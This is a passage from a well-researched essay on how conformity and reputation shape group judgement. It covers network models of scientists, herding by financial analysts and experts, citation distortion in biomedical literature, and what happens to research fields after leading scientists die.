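*Generalizing Condorcet’s Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) supports Zollman's side. It proves that a group can be more accurate when its members influence each other than when they vote individually. The proof uses a "voter model", in which people repeatedly copy their neighbours, except for a few who never change their minds.

Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, are optimistic about the long run only. In their model, a randomly chosen person in each round receives some private evidence and then publicly declares for one of two views. She cares partly about saying what is true and partly about agreeing with her neighbours. Let t be the weight she puts on truth, between 0 and 1, and P the probability she assigns to her own view. If all her neighbours have declared for the other view, she dissents only if

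2tP > 1

To dissent alone, someone with t = 0.8 needs to be more than 62.5% sure, and someone with t = 0.6 more than 83% sure. Someone with t at one half or below will never do it. Listeners don't know anyone's t, but they understand this reasoning. When a person contradicts all her neighbours, they infer that she probably has strong evidence and cares about the truth, so a lone dissenter moves opinion more than anyone else. But lone dissenters are rare, and on average people reveal most when their neighbours are evenly divided and they can say what they think without social penalty.

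Mohseni and Williams prove that every such community eventually believes and declares the truth, whatever its network looks like. But in simulations of 100 rounds, rings did best, and stars, in which everyone's only link is to one central person, did worst. A person with a single neighbour always faces a unanimous majority, so her declarations reveal little about her evidence.

Groups in Weatherall and O'Connor's model can stay wrong indefinitely, so the two papers seem to contradict each other. Their results differ because they make different assumptions about where evidence comes from and what people learn from one another.

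| Model | Source of evidence | What people see | Effect of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zollman (2010) | One private signal each, at the start | Opinions | Often helps, by pooling the signals |
| Mohseni and Williams | New private signals, whatever anyone declares | Opinions | Slows learning but cannot stop it |
| Weatherall and O’Connor | Only the treatments that people use | Actions and results | Can stop learning for good |

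Mohseni and Williams's proof also assumes that there is no limit to how strong a piece of evidence can be, and that some people care almost entirely about the truth. Together these assumptions ensure that somebody will eventually speak up against any false consensus. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, everyone has the same k, and if k is high enough, no evidence can make anyone be the first to dissent.

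The gap between the models narrows when Weatherall and O'Connor let doctors occasionally ignore social pressure and act on their own beliefs. Groups still get stuck if this happens rarely, but if it happens more often, somebody keeps producing evidence about B and groups become increasingly likely to learn the truth. In fully connected groups, strong conformity can then even improve decisions, because it stops the group from settling too soon and leaves a few people testing the minority view.

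Orzach's model, described earlier, also seems to conflict with theirs, because it implies that people who want only to act like their neighbours can still learn efficiently. This is probably because people in that model can adjust their actions by degrees, so even a small change reveals some of what they know, whereas a doctor can only use the new treatment or not use it.

So conformity should do the most harm when people can learn about an option only by choosing it, and when each choice is all or nothing. Much of medicine meets these conditions, but the bridge example does not, because rust appears under the deck regardless of what the committee believes.

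### Does less communication make scientists more reliable?

Sparse networks may also help for a reason unrelated to conformity. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied the same kind of model without social pressure and found that groups could be more reliable when their members saw fewer of their colleagues' results. If a good treatment happens to produce a run of poor results, everyone in a fully connected group hears about it at once and may abandon the treatment. In a ring, the news spreads slowly, so somebody far away is probably still using the treatment and may later persuade the others to return to it. Sparse groups learn more slowly, however. Philosophers call this gain in reliability the Zollman effect, and some have taken it as a reason to think that scientists can share too much.

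The effect is fragile. In Zollman's simulations, the two treatments worked 50% and 50.1% of the time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) varied these numbers. With six researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 53%. The advantage was larger when researchers ran fewer trials per round.

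Even at Zollman's own success rates, the ring made large groups almost no more accurate. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.1% of the time and the ring always found it. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse networks help only when the problem is hard because the group is small, the data are few or the options are nearly equal. Scientists seldom know in advance whether their problem is hard in this way, since they are still trying to find out how much the options differ. Collecting more data, or getting some people to test an option they think is worse, improves accuracy without the long delay of a sparse network. These models still support Zollman's more general point that a group benefits if its members disagree for a while before they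 settle.

Conformity gives a stronger reason to care about network structure, at least in Weatherall and O'Connor's results. With almost no pressure to conform, the different networks did about equally well, but at k = 0.1 the ring beat the ring with a central member by 30 points. The ring did better because its members had fewer people to please, not because they saw less data. In the model, the same links carry both evidence and pressure, but in real life the two can come from different people, as when a doctor reads journals from all over the world but worries only about what the colleagues on her ward think.

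O'Connor is an author of both papers, and the same test of robustness applies to the conformity model. Weatherall and O'Connor say many of their detailed findings change with the model's settings. They are confident only that conformity generally makes groups less accurate, which held for nearly all the networks and success rates they tried. They present permanent splits between cliques only as a possibility. Nobody has measured k for real doctors, so we can't use the model to estimate how much conformity delayed hand washing, if it did at all.

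### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly supports the view that conformity's effect depends on the setting. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) simulated agents that learned by trial and error how to balance being right against agreeing with others. On a small network modelled on the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, some conformity helped the agents guess correctly more often midway through a task, especially when they could rarely communicate. On larger networks, accuracy dropped sharply once the weight on agreement passed about 0.3 for one modelled on the social media site Bluesky and about 0.45 for one modelled on the US Congress. The paper's suggested explanation is that agents with no evidence of their own guessed at once instead of waiting, and their guesses drowned out the informed ones.

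Groups can also lose variety in their ideas even when no one is seeking approval. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), simulated scientists who strongly preferred to copy theories that appeared to outperform their own converged on a narrow set of theories, so they explored fewer alternatives. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which strong conformity in a dense network led language models to a confident wrong answer.

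In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) left conformity out of their model and asked what scientists need to tell one another for a better theory to spread. Their simulated chemists weighed two theories of burning. Under the older theory, a burning material releases a substance called phlogiston, so it should lose weight. Under the newer one, it takes in oxygen, so it should gain weight. Eight chemists measured how much gas the material took up, and eight measured its change in weight, which was always a gain in the simulation.

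When the chemists shared only what each theory predicted, those who measured weight came to favour oxygen and those who measured gas came to favour phlogiston, although the two groups were in contact throughout. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen.

The doctors who adopted chlorine washing but kept their old theory of disease were in a somewhat similar position, because they had learned that washing worked without being persuaded of the explanation. But Hallgren and colleagues assume that scientists honestly report their support for a theory, and a wish to conform is most likely to distort those reports. Maitland, for example, could describe what he had seen in Turkey more safely than he could recommend it.

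## Financial analysts: when a reputation is safer inside the consensus

Weatherall and O'Connor assumed that the doctors in their model wanted to conform, but did not say why. People who sell advice have one clear reason to conform. Clients and employers judge them by how their forecasts turn out, and may forgive a mistake more readily if everyone else made it too. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for one's reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. Economists now use the term "reputational herding" for agreeing with others because a lone error would harm one's standing more than a shared one.

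Analysts at brokerage firms are good subjects for studying consensus pressure because they publish their forecasts of companies' earnings. Anyone can compare a forecast with the consensus (the average of the analysts' forecasts) and, soon afterward, with the earnings the company reports.

### Wrong alone and wrong together

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents the standard model, in which two managers, here called Anna and Ben, decide whether to invest in the same kind of project.

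1. Each manager is either "smart" or "dumb". Nobody knows which, including the managers.
2. Each receives a private signal about whether the project will pay. A smart manager's signal is informative, while a dumb manager's is noise.
3. Anna decides in public. Ben sees her choice and then makes his own.
4. Everyone learns whether the project was a good one, and employers revise their opinions of both managers.

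The managers care only about those opinions. The model also assumes that smart managers tend to see the same thing. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) describes them as observing "a piece of the same truth". So if Anna and Ben disagree, at least one of them is probably dumb.

For example, suppose each manager has an even chance of being smart and the project has an even chance of succeeding. Two smart managers always see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. A dumb manager's signal is a coin toss.

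Suppose Anna was right and Ben was wrong. They can't both be smart. The chance of this result is 0.40 if only Anna is smart, 0.10 if only Ben is, and 0.25 if neither is. The three cases were equally likely beforehand, so the chance that Ben is smart is 0.10 out of 0.75, or 13%. If both were wrong, they may both be smart and have seen the same misleading signal, so the chance that Ben is smart is higher, at 46%.

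| Ben's result | Smart managers see the same signal, right 80% of the time | The same, but right 60% of the time | Smart managers see independent signals, right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, like Anna | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Right alone | 53% | 40% | 62% |
| Wrong, like Anna | 46% | 57% | 29% |
| Wrong alone | 13% | 27% | 29% |

Anna invests, but Ben's signal is bad. The two signals cancel, so he thinks the project has an even chance. In the first column, staying out would leave him with an average reputation of 33% and investing would leave him with 56%, so he invests. Employers who understand his reasoning will learn nothing from his agreement and will still think he has a 50% chance of being smart, but that is better than 33%. A third manager and everyone after her would be in the same position as Ben.

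If employers judge dissenters this way, Ben would have to be about 92% sure that Anna was wrong before he would gain by saying so. The employers would in effect be rewarding him for matching her, much as Hung and Plott paid their players to match others.

The second column matches Keynes's remark. When even smart managers are right only 60% of the time, Ben looks better if he is wrong along with Anna than if he is right when she is wrong. Because the outcome is so hard to predict, a correct call proves little, and agreement is a better sign of ability. Reputational herding may therefore be strongest where forecasts are least reliable.

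Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers would not herd if smart managers' signals were independent. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this is true only in a special case, which in the example is a project with exactly even odds. Suppose instead that everyone starts 60% confident of success. Anna gets a good signal and invests. Ben's bad signal cancels hers, so he is again 60% confident. In the last column, he looks better if he is right, whatever Anna did, so he bets on the more likely outcome and invests. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that herding is certain to begin in a long enough line of such managers.

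Owners can lose money this way. If a project earns $1 million when it succeeds and loses $2 million when it fails, a 60% chance of success means an average loss of $200,000. An owner who knew both signals would refuse it. Ben invests because his reputation depends on whether he is right, not on how much a mistake costs.

So managers may herd even when they cannot share the blame, although sharing it gives them another reason to.

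### Withholding the truth to avoid looking biased

An adviser may fear looking biased more than looking incompetent. In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris described an honest adviser who wants her client to make the right decision. The client knows that some advisers always push for one particular option. The honest adviser cares about her reputation only because she wants the client to believe her next time.

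Morris's example was a social scientist who concludes that affirmative action is a bad policy but fears that saying so will make her sound racist. A stock analyst could face the same problem. In a simple example, half of all analysts are biased and always say "buy", while the other half say "buy" only when their evidence is favourable, and that evidence is right 80% of the time. If an analyst says "buy" and the share price rises, the chance that she is honest falls from 50% to 44%. Only honest analysts say "hold", so even a mistaken "hold" is better for her reputation than a correct "buy".

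An honest analyst who cares enough about being believed later will say "hold" even when she knows the share is worth buying. As more of the honest analysts do this, "buy" becomes an even clearer sign of bias, so biased analysts who want to be believed also have a reason to avoid it. Morris proved that if advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice conveys no information.

Willer's wine tasters criticised a dissenter, perhaps to look sincere, whereas Morris's adviser hides something true to look unbiased, and she need not be in a minority to do so. If biased advisers favour the popular view, her fear of looking biased could even push her away from it. That fear protects a consensus only when people associate the evidence against it with a disreputable group.

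Investors have reason to be suspicious of optimistic analysts. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to better jobs, even after allowing for accuracy. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering shares that their own firm had helped to sell.

Clients may eventually stop asking for advice. In a 2003 model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, a good expert avoids the right action because a bad expert would also choose it. An honest mechanic, for example, might refuse to replace engines that really are worn out. Customers realise his advice is now useless and stay away, so he gets no chance to prove himself.

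### A reputation that nobody tests

Experts can also escape scrutiny because people trust them too much. In *Pundits and Quacks*, Rudiger and Vigier (2014) try to explain why some financial experts who backed worthless assets kept excellent reputations until the market collapsed. Their model has a dealer who sets prices, one expert, and a series of traders who each trade once.

The asset is worth either 1 or −1, with equal probability. A good expert has information about its value, and a bad one has none. Each trader reads the latest report before the dealer does, and may also notice evidence that the expert is informed. Other people can see whether the trader buys or sells, but not the evidence he noticed.

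Suppose the market is 90% confident that the expert is good, meaning that his reports are right 70% of the time. His earlier reports have been evenly balanced, so the price is about 0. When a positive report arrives, one trader finds evidence of skill and values the asset at 0.40. Another looks for such evidence, finds none, and lowers his confidence to 82%. He still values the asset at 0.33, so he buys too. The two trades look the same, so nobody learns that the second trader had doubts.

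Rudiger and Vigier call this a reputational cascade. While it lasts, traders follow the reports whatever they think of the expert, and a bad expert can avoid detection by publishing the kind of reports a good one would. A cascade can begin whether the expert is good or bad, however low his initial reputation.

It almost always ends, because the reports push the price away from what doubters think the asset is worth. Once positive reports outnumber negative ones by ten, the market price in the example is about 0.90. A trader whose confidence is 82% values the asset at only 0.82, so he sells even if the newest report is positive, and his trade now reveals his doubts. From then on a bad expert's reputation tends to fall, and the price eventually returns to 0.

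The model doesn't specify how many years this takes, and a correction that comes after many people have bought at 0.90 does little to help them. No cascade begins if the dealer reads the report before setting the price, because a trader can then profit only from his own opinion of the expert, and his trades always reveal that opinion.

### What happened to bold analysts

Scharfstein and Stein's theory implies that analysts with no track record should stay closest to the consensus. One forecast can greatly change an employer's opinion of a newcomer, but not of someone with twenty years of results.

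Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, used a database of brokerage forecasts to test whether analysts risk their jobs by departing from the consensus. They called a forecast bold if it was far from the consensus, and they counted analysts who disappeared from the database as having lost their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy.

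Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as they would if they knew about the penalty. But they could also have been forecasting honestly, because someone with little information of her own should stay close to the average, just as a player with a weak signal in the urn game should often copy. The job losses are better evidence for reputational herding, though an analyst who leaves the database may have taken a better-paid job at a hedge fund. If bold young analysts attract such offers, some of the departures that look like punishment were moves to better jobs.

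Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, also found that boldness increased with experience, past accuracy and the size of the analyst's firm. Bold forecasts were more accurate than those near the consensus, so employers who discourage them may be discouraging some of their analysts' best work.

Later research suggests that experience may not remove the penalty. Altinkiliç, a researcher at the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, and her colleagues found that top banks in particular punish analysts for being bold, according to the school. They also found that banks punish excessive optimism, which seems to conflict with Hong and Kubik's results. One possible reason is that Hong and Kubik's data covered the stock market boom of the late 1990s, when they found that optimism was especially well rewarded.

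### Analysts who exaggerate their differences

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) found in *Who herds?* that analysts' forecasts lie further from the consensus than their real opinions do, the opposite of what we would expect if analysts feared standing out.

Researchers couldn't observe analysts' real opinions, so they checked whether actual earnings came in above or below each forecast. Suppose the consensus for a company is earnings of $1.00 a share, and an analyst's honest estimate is $1.10. Actual earnings should come in above $1.10 about as often as below it. If she moves her forecast toward the consensus and publishes $1.05, earnings will usually be higher than her forecast. If she exaggerates her disagreement and publishes $1.20, they will usually be lower.

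The test measures the share of forecasts above the consensus that were too high and the share of forecasts below it that were too low. The average of the two shares should be 50% if analysts are honest, less if they herd, and more if they exaggerate. Averaging protects the test against surprises that affect everyone. An unexpected recession might make 70% of the high forecasts too high, but it would also make only about 30% of the low forecasts too low.

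Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts systematically overshot in the direction of their private information, which economists call anti-herding. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) used the same test and got the same result for Germany.

The evidence from currency forecasts is more mixed. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied forecasts for nine currencies up to December 2024, most with an average of about 40 to 50 forecasters. Tests of whether forecasters revised their figures towards the current consensus suggested herding in 86% of cases. But forecasters who react to the same news will move together without copying each other. The share fell to 44% when the tests used an earlier consensus, which forecasters could have seen. Tests based on forecast errors found neither herding nor anti-herding about half the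 time, and leaned towards anti-herding in the rest.

Analysts who exaggerate may be overconfident rather than trying to stand out. Players in the urn experiments gave their own evidence too much weight even though they had no clients to impress. Allayioti and Garratt think most of the differences between currency forecasters come from varied opinions and random error.

Still, reputation can reward dissent, depending on whether an employer or client is looking for the best forecaster or trying to get rid of the worst. Suppose nine analysts predict that a company's profits will rise, and the tenth thinks there is a 70% chance they are right. If the analysts who are right share a prize, joining the others gives her a 70% chance of a tenth of it, while disagreeing gives her a 30% chance of all of it, which is worth over four times as much. Now suppose she has the same information and opinion,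 but her firm dismisses anyone who is wrong alone. Disagreeing then gives her a 70% chance of losing her job, while joining the others gives her no chance of losing it.

Awards, publicity and clients who want something they can't get elsewhere all resemble the prize. But awards may matter to only a few analysts. Altinkiliç notes that one or two analysts in each industry win the main investor award each year, out of more than 4,000 in total.

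A good reputation also makes dissent safer. In the *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* model, highly regarded experts herd less because they trust their own signals more and can better survive a mistake. Similarly, Hong, Kubik and Solomon's results are compatible with Bernhardt's because young analysts may hold back while established ones exaggerate, and a test that pools them can still find exaggeration on average.

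The two habits affect a group very differently. If every analyst doubles her distance from the consensus, a reader who knows this can halve that distance to recover her opinion, but the reader can't recover the opinion of an analyst who copies the consensus.

Copying can make a forecaster more accurate while making the group's average forecast less accurate. If two forecasters predict growth of 1% and 4% and the economy grows by 2%, their average of 2.5% is off by half a point. If the second forecaster had copied the first, her error would have fallen from two points to one, but the error of the average would have risen to one point. In general, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance, which measures how much they differ.

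Over about two decades, the Blue Chip forecasters, a panel that predicts American economic growth, came to disagree much less, and their long-term consensus became less accurate. Ferderer and Freedman (2017) attribute this to herding and argue that outside changes had weakened the incentive to stand out. The forecasters may also have adopted similar models without trying to agree, which would reduce the variety of their forecasts just as effectively.

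### Whether experts should confer before giving advice

*Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2023) shows that a client who tries to prevent herding by keeping her advisers apart, as academic journals do with a paper's referees, sometimes makes matters worse.

In their model, two experts each have a private signal and want the client to think they are competent. The client eventually learns the truth. For example, a council might ask two engineers about a bridge, with each engineer's inspection giving the right answer 70% of the time.

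If everyone is 75% sure beforehand that a bridge is sound, an engineer who finds something wrong will still think it 56% likely to be sound. She expects a warning to make her look mistaken, so she keeps quiet. A colleague who has also found something wrong keeps quiet for the same reason. If they had talked to each other first, they would have thought the bridge 64% likely to be unsound, and would have said so.

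Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge that everyone is only 60% sure is sound. One bad inspection is enough to make an engineer think the bridge is probably unsound. If the engineers report separately, each says what she found. But if they confer and discover that their findings conflict, their confidence that the bridge is sound returns to 60%. Neither wants to be the one who may have been wrong, so they jointly call the bridge sound. The council can't tell whether their findings conflicted or both inspections were reassuring.

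| Initial confidence that the bridge is sound | Engineers advise separately | Engineers confer first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70% | The council learns both findings | The council learns at most part of what they found |
| 70 to 81% | The council learns nothing | The council can learn whether both found something wrong |
| Above 81% | The council learns nothing | The council learns nothing |

Above 81%, the engineers may keep quiet even when they believe there is a danger. At 82%, two bad inspections make the bridge 54% likely to be unsound, but the engineers still call it sound. That answer is safe because it doesn't reveal what each of them found. If the bridge fails, the council may suppose that only one of them had found the fault, and each can hope to be taken for that one.

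Catonini and colleagues mention the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger as a case in which a joint recommendation hid disagreement. The example is imperfect because managers overruled engineers who had openly objected, but it shows what can be lost when a group sends its superiors only one answer.

Having the experts speak in turn doesn't solve the problem. If they are equally able, the second does no better than she would alone, and sometimes copies the first. Larger groups gain more from conferring. With enough experts, just knowing that most of them found something wrong is very strong evidence, and enough contrary findings can overcome almost any initial confidence.

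The best arrangement also depends on what the client has to decide. If the council can only open or close the bridge, and both mistakes would be equally bad, it needs to know only which answer is more likely. In the model, the engineers can always tell it that after conferring, as long as the initial confidence is no higher than 81%. If the council could also impose a weight limit, it would want to know how uncertain the engineers were. It would then learn more by asking them separately when opinion is evenly divided at the start.

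All this assumes that the experts tell each other the truth. In the model they have no reason to mislead each other, because neither is trying to outshine the other. But two analysts competing for the same award would have a reason to withhold their best evidence.

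## Authority in biomedicine: a citation network and the deaths of leading scientists

A company's actual earnings soon show whether an analyst's forecast was right, but a claim about the cause of a disease can go untested for years. Most of the scientists who repeat the claim have never checked it. They cite earlier papers, and a claim that many papers repeat comes to look established. Two studies have measured how scientific views gain and keep this authority. One followed a single claim through 15 years of medical papers, and the other looked at what happened to thousands of small research fields when a leading scientist died.

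### How one claim spread

Sporadic inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease associated with ageing. Many researchers believe that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the Harvard neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced the origins of the support for this claim, which at least 200 journal articles had presented as likely or as fact.

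He searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for English-language articles that might mention muscle disease together with β-amyloid or the molecules from which cells make it, and found 766. Of these, 242 contained statements about whether these molecules are abnormally present in the patients' muscle fibres, as the theory requires. For each statement he recorded which papers it cited and whether it supported the claim, weakened it or was neutral. A colleague checked 17% of this work, including every paper that reported relevant data. The resulting network linked the 242 papers through 675 citations.

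Ten of the papers reported experiments that bore directly on the claim. Four supported it and six weakened or refuted it. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones, about 50 each, while the six critical ones received about two each.

The critical papers were not obviously worse than the supportive ones. Three of them, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. They reported no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data, so treating those two as separate confirmations would give that data too much weight. None of the four included a count of affected fibres, and their chemical tests could not reliably tell β-amyloid from the protein it is made from.

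The same laboratory had produced two of the six critical papers. One reported that β-amyloid came from immune cells invading the muscle, and that this also happened in other inflammatory muscle diseases. The researchers never cited those data again, though they cited other experimental papers about β-amyloid 104 times. A critical result apparently counted against a paper regardless of who had obtained it.

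### Citation bias, amplification and invention

Greenberg divided the distortions he found into three kinds.

Citation bias is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. For example, some researchers made cells or mice overproduce the precursor of β-amyloid and presented them as models of the disease. These models are good only if patients' muscles also overproduce the precursor. In 17 papers about such models, 31 of the 32 citations to the experimental evidence went to the four supportive papers. Other researchers then cited the models as support for the original claim, which made the argument circular.

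Amplification is the growth of a claim's support through citations to papers that contain no data about it, such as reviews. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, which are chains of papers in which each cites the next. From 1996 to 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold to 636, and supportive paths increased 777-fold to 220,553. By 2007, the critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths.

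The number of paths is less damning than it sounds, because a true claim in a busy field would show the same rapid growth. If ten papers appear one after another and each cites all the earlier ones, they contain only 45 citations, but 256 paths lead from the tenth paper back to the first. The concentration of the paths is more revealing, since 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group. A reader who followed the references back would usually have reached the evidence that this group had chosen to mention.

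Invention is the creation of apparent facts through citation. One paper suggested that β-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated without qualification that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 27 papers that made some version of this claim about timing, and nine of the 37 citations given for it were to papers that did not discuss timing.

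His category of invention also included citing a paper for something it did not find. One of the critical papers reported no β-amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation of the claim.

A claim can gain much support in print this way without any new evidence. Suppose a laboratory reports one encouraging experiment, two reviews mention it, and a team that breeds mice cites all three papers. The next reader sees four papers in favour of the claim, though only one tested it. If none of the four mentions a contrary experiment, she has little reason to look for one.

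Greenberg tried to show how much the neglect of contrary evidence mattered by editing the network. He ranked papers' authority with a formula similar to those search engines use to rank web pages. In the original network, the ten most authoritative papers all supported the claim. He then altered every supportive statement so that it also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time, and five of the six critical papers became authorities too. This is partly because a paper's score rises when more papers cite it, but the result shows that the critical papers had appeared early enough to become authorities if people had cited them.

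The distortions also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and received nine, all of which the agency had funded. Eight contained citation bias or invention. Of their 23 citations to the experimental evidence, only one acknowledged a result against the claim, and two cited a critical paper as if it supported the claim. One proposal stated as fact that β-amyloid builds up early in the disease, "justifying our focused investigation", although this was only a hypothesis or a likelihood in the papers it cited.

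Because he saw only successful proposals, we can't tell whether the distortions helped anyone win funding. Applicants who described the evidence fairly may have won it just as often.

### What the network leaves open

Greenberg did no experiments on muscle, and people can cite badly in support of a true claim, so his study doesn't show that the claim is false. Specialists were still arguing about the disease's origins in 2015, when Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues published *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* with the subtitle "the inflammatory egg comes before the degenerative chicken".

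The network also doesn't show why people cited as they did. Many may not have known about the critical data, which none of the review articles mentioned. Others stood to gain from repeating the accepted view, because the NIH generally wanted proposals to have a strong hypothesis based on the current literature. Researchers who find something in a muscle sample can also build a research programme on it, whereas a negative result leaves them little more to write about.

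People can also leave out contrary evidence because they forget it. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop recalls giving talks that cited three twin studies showing a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two she left out a fourth study with very different results, although she knew it well and had worked with the people who did it. She noticed the omission only when she came to write a review.

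Carelessness may explain much of the invention. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references in medical papers against their sources. They found that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source, with no improvement since the 1980s. At that rate, a claim that passes through five citations has about a one-in-three chance of being seriously misrepresented at least once.

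On the same basis, about three of the 37 citations about timing would be expected to be seriously wrong, but nine were to papers that didn't discuss the subject. The numbers are small, and myositis researchers may have been careless more often than most. But careless readers tend to find what they expect, so innocent errors can also favour an accepted view.

Greenberg suggested that the claim might be an information cascade. The term fits only loosely, because people in a cascade ignore their own evidence, and most of those who cited the claim probably had none. It better fits the laboratory that stopped citing its own contrary result, though the laboratory may have had other reasons for stopping.

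Public evidence should also have broken a cascade easily. The critical papers on β-amyloid, unlike Semmelweis's best results, had been in print for about 12 years when Greenberg did his study, yet the claim was still gaining support. But publishing evidence does not ensure that everyone in a field sees it, whereas all the players in the urn game would see evidence that was made public.

### Citation bias in other fields

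Greenberg picked one claim because it mattered to his specialty, and it may be an unusually bad case. Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, pooled the evidence from 52 studies of citation bias across the sciences. Papers with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as papers without them. Papers that explicitly claimed support for their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many as papers that did not. Twenty-nine of the studies found a bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences.

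These ratios are large enough to mislead a reader who relies on reference lists, but they are far below the ratio of more than twenty to one in the myositis papers.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the bias. One study of 458 medical articles found that those with significant results received twice as many citations, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the journal's prestige. That might mean people just cite prominent journals. Gøtzsche objects in *Citation bias* that a significant result may be what got the paper into a prominent journal, so the adjustment could hide a real bias. He also complains that Duyx and colleagues overlooked his own 1987 study, although three of the papers they included had cited it.

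Citation bias can also favor unsupportive trials. Gøtzsche describes a study that found reviews of pneumococcal vaccines were twice as likely to cite an unsupportive trial as a supportive one. Most of the unsupportive trials were newer, so the reviewers may only have preferred recent work.

A later study of six biomedical topics, *Citation bias and other determinants of citation in biomedical research* (2021), found citation bias in four. In all six, researchers were more likely to cite their own papers and those by authors with more authority. A well-known scientist's view therefore has an advantage before anyone considers the evidence for it.

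Some of the bias seems to come from a general preference for positive findings. *Selective citation in scientific literature* examined research on the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Positive studies were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited, whichever conclusion the citing paper reached. People who cite this way may not look closely at the data. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* examined research on whether swimming in chlorinated pools gives children asthma. It found that a paper's stated conclusion affected how often others cited it, while the conclusion its data supported seemed to make no difference.

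Elsewhere the bias looks more partisan. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* examined reviews of trials that tested whether changing dietary fat helped people with heart disease. Reviews that favoured the diets overwhelmingly cited only the favourable data and left out the rest without criticising it. Other reviews were much more balanced. In a divided field like this, someone still cites the contrary evidence, but a reader who sees reviews from only one side may never learn of the dispute.

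*Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* found that trials favouring tPA, a clot-dissolving drug that doctors use in emergencies, received nearly ten times as many citations as trials with negative results. However, there were only eight tPA trials, and researchers may cite a successful trial for ordinary reasons, such as to explain why doctors use the drug.

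Citation bias also acts on a literature that is already missing some negative results. *Can you trust the published literature?* describes how failure to publish some trials, selective reporting of results and favourable wording made the evidence for antidepressants look stronger, and how citation bias then made it look stronger still.

Most of these studies compare papers with different results, so they don't show what happens when somebody criticises a particular paper. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, collected over 3,000 letters in leading journals that criticised specific papers. They matched each criticised paper with a similar one from the same journal that had received no such letter, and found no clear difference in how fast citations to the two grew over the next three years. In the general science journals,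 only about 10% of the papers that cited a criticised paper also cited the letter, and in the physics journals about 15%. Both shares fell with time.

Chen and colleagues think that most people who cited the papers had never seen the letters. Some may have read a letter and found it unconvincing, or cited the paper for a method nobody had disputed. But papers that cited both a letter and its target tended to be close to the target in subject, which suggests that specialists knew of the criticism and outsiders missed it. Citations are also a crude measure of belief, since a letter may have made readers more cautious about a paper they still cited.

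### Fields that lost a star

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die, which people usually shorten to "science advances one funeral at a time". Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. They identified 12,935 elite scientists using criteria such as prizes, grants and citations, and studied the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

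To define a field without relying on who cited whom, the researchers took each paper on which a star was the senior author in the last five years of the star's life. They used PubMed's software to find other papers with similar subject terms, titles and abstracts. For a paper on yeast from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, the software found 72 related papers. Each such cluster counted as a field, so one star could have several, and the 452 stars had 3,076 in all.

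The researchers compared the dead stars' fields with 31,142 fields of stars who were still alive. They matched the papers that defined the fields by journal, year, number of authors and citations, and chose living stars within five years of the dead star's age. They also assigned each comparison field the dead star's year of death, as if its own star had died then.

The comparison is necessary because such fields tend to shrink with age anyway. Suppose outsiders' output falls by 10% after a star's death but by 17% in the comparison fields over the same period. The field that lost its star then has about 8% more work by outsiders than expected.

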